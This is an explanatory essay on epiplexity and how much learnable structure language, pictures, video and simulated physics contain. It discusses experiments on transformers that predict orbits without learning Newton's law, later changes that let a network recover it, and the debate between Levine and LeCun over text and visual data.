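The gap between language and pictures is large, but its size is uncertain. The constants for language come from a 2022 study and those for pictures and video from a 2020 study that counted parameters differently, so Finzi and colleagues had to convert them. The exponent for raw pictures rises from 0.57 to 0.82 and then falls to 0.40 as resolution increases, which looks more like uncertainty in the fits than a fact about pictures. A language token also usually covers several characters, while a raw picture token covers only one brightness value, so equal numbers of tokens are not equal amounts of data.

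The area method can also make data look richer than it is when a network learns slowly. If the network is badly suited to the data, its loss may fall slowly and leave a large area under the curve, even though a better learner would quickly find a short model. The researchers used the student–teacher method for the smaller comparison, and its results also depend on how the network learns.

Even with these uncertainties, a limited learner can learn far more from either kind of data than the laws of physics contain. The figure for language is more than 500,000 times the length of Hutter's ten-page program, and the lowest figure for pictures is about 8,000 times its length.

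*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) extends the theory to markets. A risk model can learn a great deal from a program that simulates financial crises, because the model receives only the simulated prices and has to find its own description of them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply. The laws of physics correspond to the simulator's code, but they help only a learner with enough compute to run them. There seem to be no published epiplexity measurements on telescope images or sensor readings yet, and no independent replication of the comparison between text and pictures.

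### Does more structure help with new tasks?

Finzi and colleagues gave a network the same chess games in two formats. The first listed the moves and then the final position, which a reader can work out by replaying the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the network had to predict a sequence of moves that led to it. The second format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two formats hardly differed.

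The researchers then trained both networks a little further on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The networks were about equally good at finding the best move in difficult puzzles, but the network trained with the final position first was significantly more accurate at judging how far ahead one player was on a nine-step scale. The additional structure therefore helped mainly with the second task.

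Finzi and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens. Their method continually shifted the training mixture towards the kinds of text on which the loss was falling fastest. The resulting model did better on seven tasks than one trained on an ordinary mixture, and its data had higher estimated epiplexity. The higher estimate is unsurprising, because the method selects for almost exactly what the estimate measures. The task results are more informative, but the experiment compared two selections of text, so it does not show that text is more useful than physical data.

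### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits offer a cleaner test of whether a network finds a short physical law, because the law is already known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position.

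The network's predictions for solar systems it was not trained on accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. It could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

Under Newton's laws, the next position depends only on the state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network used this state by creating 100 small datasets in which the correct answer was a simple function of it. They trained the network further on each dataset and examined its answers for cases not in that dataset. A network that relied on the state would give similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

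They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. It did poorly on our own solar system after seeing 1 per cent of the true forces. For a larger set of 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve the distance at all. When a learner received the true state instead of the trajectory, the search recovered Newton's law from every sample.

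The experiment shows only that the network did not apply one common law. It does not show that the network contained five strange laws of gravity, because a search for formulas returns one even when the predictions are bad, and that formula can then depend on chance features of the sample.

According to The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, people who believe that next-token prediction produces models of the world cite high benchmark scores in support. The orbital network scored almost perfectly on its own task, so high scores can be weak evidence of such a model.

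Ordinary training explains part of the failure, because it reduces residual bits without explicitly penalizing model bits. Once a patchwork of rules predicts the orbits almost perfectly, replacing it with one short law hardly improves the training score. The replacement would improve an ideal inductor's score, which counts both model bits and residual bits.

However, these data gave even an ideal inductor little reason to prefer Newton's law to Kepler's older rules. The simulation left out the small forces between planets, so each planet followed an ellipse around its sun, as Kepler had described. A program based on Kepler's rules need not be much longer than one based on Newton's. Newton's law is clearly better when the data also include tides, falling objects or planets that disturb one another, because the same short law covers them all.

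An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a network that doesn't recover the full state can still keep the part that matters for predicting the next move. Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted moves well and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

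### Three assumptions that led to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbital network had failed, starting with the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn during training that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the network Vafa's team had published had only partly learned this order. The best linear prediction of position from these lists had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect map. A circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds of points. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of computing a force that depends on distance.

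They then measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, using simple sine waves instead of orbits. The error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins was the most effective remedy, but very wide bins make the predictions less precise.

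Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This introduced the assumption that nearby positions are similar. It also let small errors accumulate when the network used its own predictions as input. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training made the network much more stable. With both changes, it fitted ellipses to the orbits and continued them, much as Kepler would have done.

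The third change was to shorten the context, which is the number of earlier positions available to the network. For a short time step Δt, one can calculate the next position from only the last two:

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) − GM · Δt² · r(now)/|r(now)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, and GM gives the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network with a long context can fit a curve to all the earlier points and extend it, and such networks learned Kepler's ellipses. When the context is very short, calculating the sun's pull is easier, and networks with short contexts developed internal representations of Newton's force.

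None of the three assumptions is specific to gravity, and each takes very few bits to state. The original network did not learn Newton's law from twenty billion tokens of orbits, but these assumptions led a network to it in a simpler setting. The bias of a standard transformer is therefore quite different from a preference for short programs. The transformer favours functions that its architecture and training method can reach easily, and changing either can change which law it learns.

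But the researchers knew which law they were looking for and chose a short context because Newton's equation needs only two positions. Their simulated planets also all orbited a sun with the same value of GM, so the experiment could not show whether the network would learn the effect of the sun's mass. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues had already recovered the law of gravity from the trajectories of bodies in the solar system, but their learner had Newton's second and third laws of motion built in.

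### Transfer between text and physical data

A model trained on text can sometimes compress physical data better than formats designed for it. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, on images and recorded speech. They converted the data into characters and used the model's predictions to encode them. Small patches of photographs shrank to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG. Speech shrank to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC.

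These figures leave out the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, far more than the one gigabyte of data in each test. They also do not show that text taught the model much about light or sound, because a model that has learned to spot repetition and gradual change in text can probably do the same with a row of pixels.

The ability seems to depend on model size. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained models with only millions of parameters on text, images, audio or combinations of them. These models did well at compressing the kinds of data they were trained on, but transferred poorly to other kinds.

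Finzi and colleagues note that training on text has also helped with robot control, mathematical proofs and time-series forecasting, while training on images or video has not usually brought such broad gains. But *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, found that models trained on video had an advantage on visual problems. It compared language models and video models, each with small trainable components added, on the same tasks, presented in the form that suited each type of model. The video models needed fewer examples to learn grid puzzles, route planning and cellular automata. These tasks depend on spatial patterns, so the result does not show that video would be better preparation for law or history.

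Training on simple programs can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on elementary cellular automata, then tested them on reasoning puzzles and chess moves, but did not test transfer to language. The most useful rules belonged to the same class as Rule 54, which had high epiplexity in experiments by Finzi and colleagues.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, using artificial languages instead of automata. They trained a model with a billion parameters on strings of matching brackets before training it on ordinary text. It then needed 33 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained only on ordinary text. A program of a few lines can generate such strings, so a network can learn something from a very simple source that helps it predict human writing.

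### Have authors already done the compression?

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, tried to explain in his 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* why video models have not learned to reason as language models have. Predicting the next frame of a video looks much like predicting the next word of a text, but Levine points out that text is produced by people, whereas video is produced by cameras. He compares internet text to the shadows in Plato's allegory, in which prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real objects. In his comparison, the text is a shadow of the human mind, and language models learn to reconstruct some of the mental representations behind it. Levine argues that they copy the results of human learning and can therefore skip much of the work of forming such representations from experience.

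Levine also thinks that a simple training algorithm can produce abilities like those of the human mind without working the way the mind does, because a model can acquire those abilities by copying what people have written. The essay is answering an argument from simplicity. Physicists accept Hooke's law for springs because it is simple and predicts well, and by the same reasoning one might conclude that the mind works like the algorithm.

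Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, draws nearly the opposite lesson about what machines should learn from. Quartz reports that he thinks scaling up language models is doomed, and lists several companies that now build "world models", which learn to simulate environments. His best-known argument compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text used to train language models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In 2024, LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes, or 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. In talks the following year he used 2 megabytes per second, which gives 10^14 bytes, about as much as a corpus of 30 trillion tokens.

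LeCun accepts that visual data are highly redundant but regards this as an advantage, because a learner can find structure only where one part of the data helps to predict another. He proposes systems that predict an abstract representation of what will happen next, rather than every pixel, and leave out unpredictable details.

The measurements on pictures count against LeCun's comparison of bytes, since nearly all the information in the pictures was random to the networks. By a very rough calculation from the scaling laws, 10^14 bytes of visual experience would have about 80 billion bits of epiplexity if they behaved like tokens from raw 32-by-32-pixel pictures, compared with about a trillion bits for 30 trillion tokens of language. The calculation extrapolates the scaling laws far beyond their data, and an optic nerve does not transmit raw pixels. Still, the calculation shows that equal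 numbers of bytes can contain very different amounts of learnable structure.

Zheng and Meister's estimate of human memory supports the same conclusion. At 10 bits per second, a child could memorise only about 600 million bits in 16,000 hours, unless children absorb much more through unconscious learning.

LeCun's proposal to ignore unpredictable detail is more convincing than his comparison of byte counts. Replacing pixels with VQ codes raised the estimated epiplexity of pictures, even though it discarded data. The low estimates for raw pictures may therefore reflect what the networks had to predict as well as what the pictures contained. Video models' success on spatial puzzles also suggests that visual data can teach some structure better than text can.

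The orbital experiments fit Levine's explanation in one respect. The original network was trained on 20 billion tokens of planetary motion without recovering Newton's law, which a textbook can state in one line because Kepler, Newton and the textbook's author had already found and described the pattern. By the earlier chain-rule argument, an ideal inductor given a corpus that includes such books has very little left to learn about the laws. A limited learner must still be able to apply them, which copying a formula from a book does not guarantee.

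But Liu and colleagues obtained a Newtonian model without using any text, so human writing is not necessary for finding a short law. Their results also suggest that part of the original failure came from how the network received the data. Something similar could be true of video models, so the lack of a human author may not fully explain their weaker reasoning.

Unlike pictures, text is written by people and consists of symbols that leave out most physical detail. These comparisons do not separate the effects of those two differences. Symbolic data that no person wrote could help to separate them, such as DNA sequences, which are strings of four symbols, or the readings of an automatic weather station, printed in the same characters as ordinary prose. If such records had as much epiplexity per character as human writing, the symbolic format might explain most of the advantage of text. If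 they had much less, Levine's explanation would be stronger.
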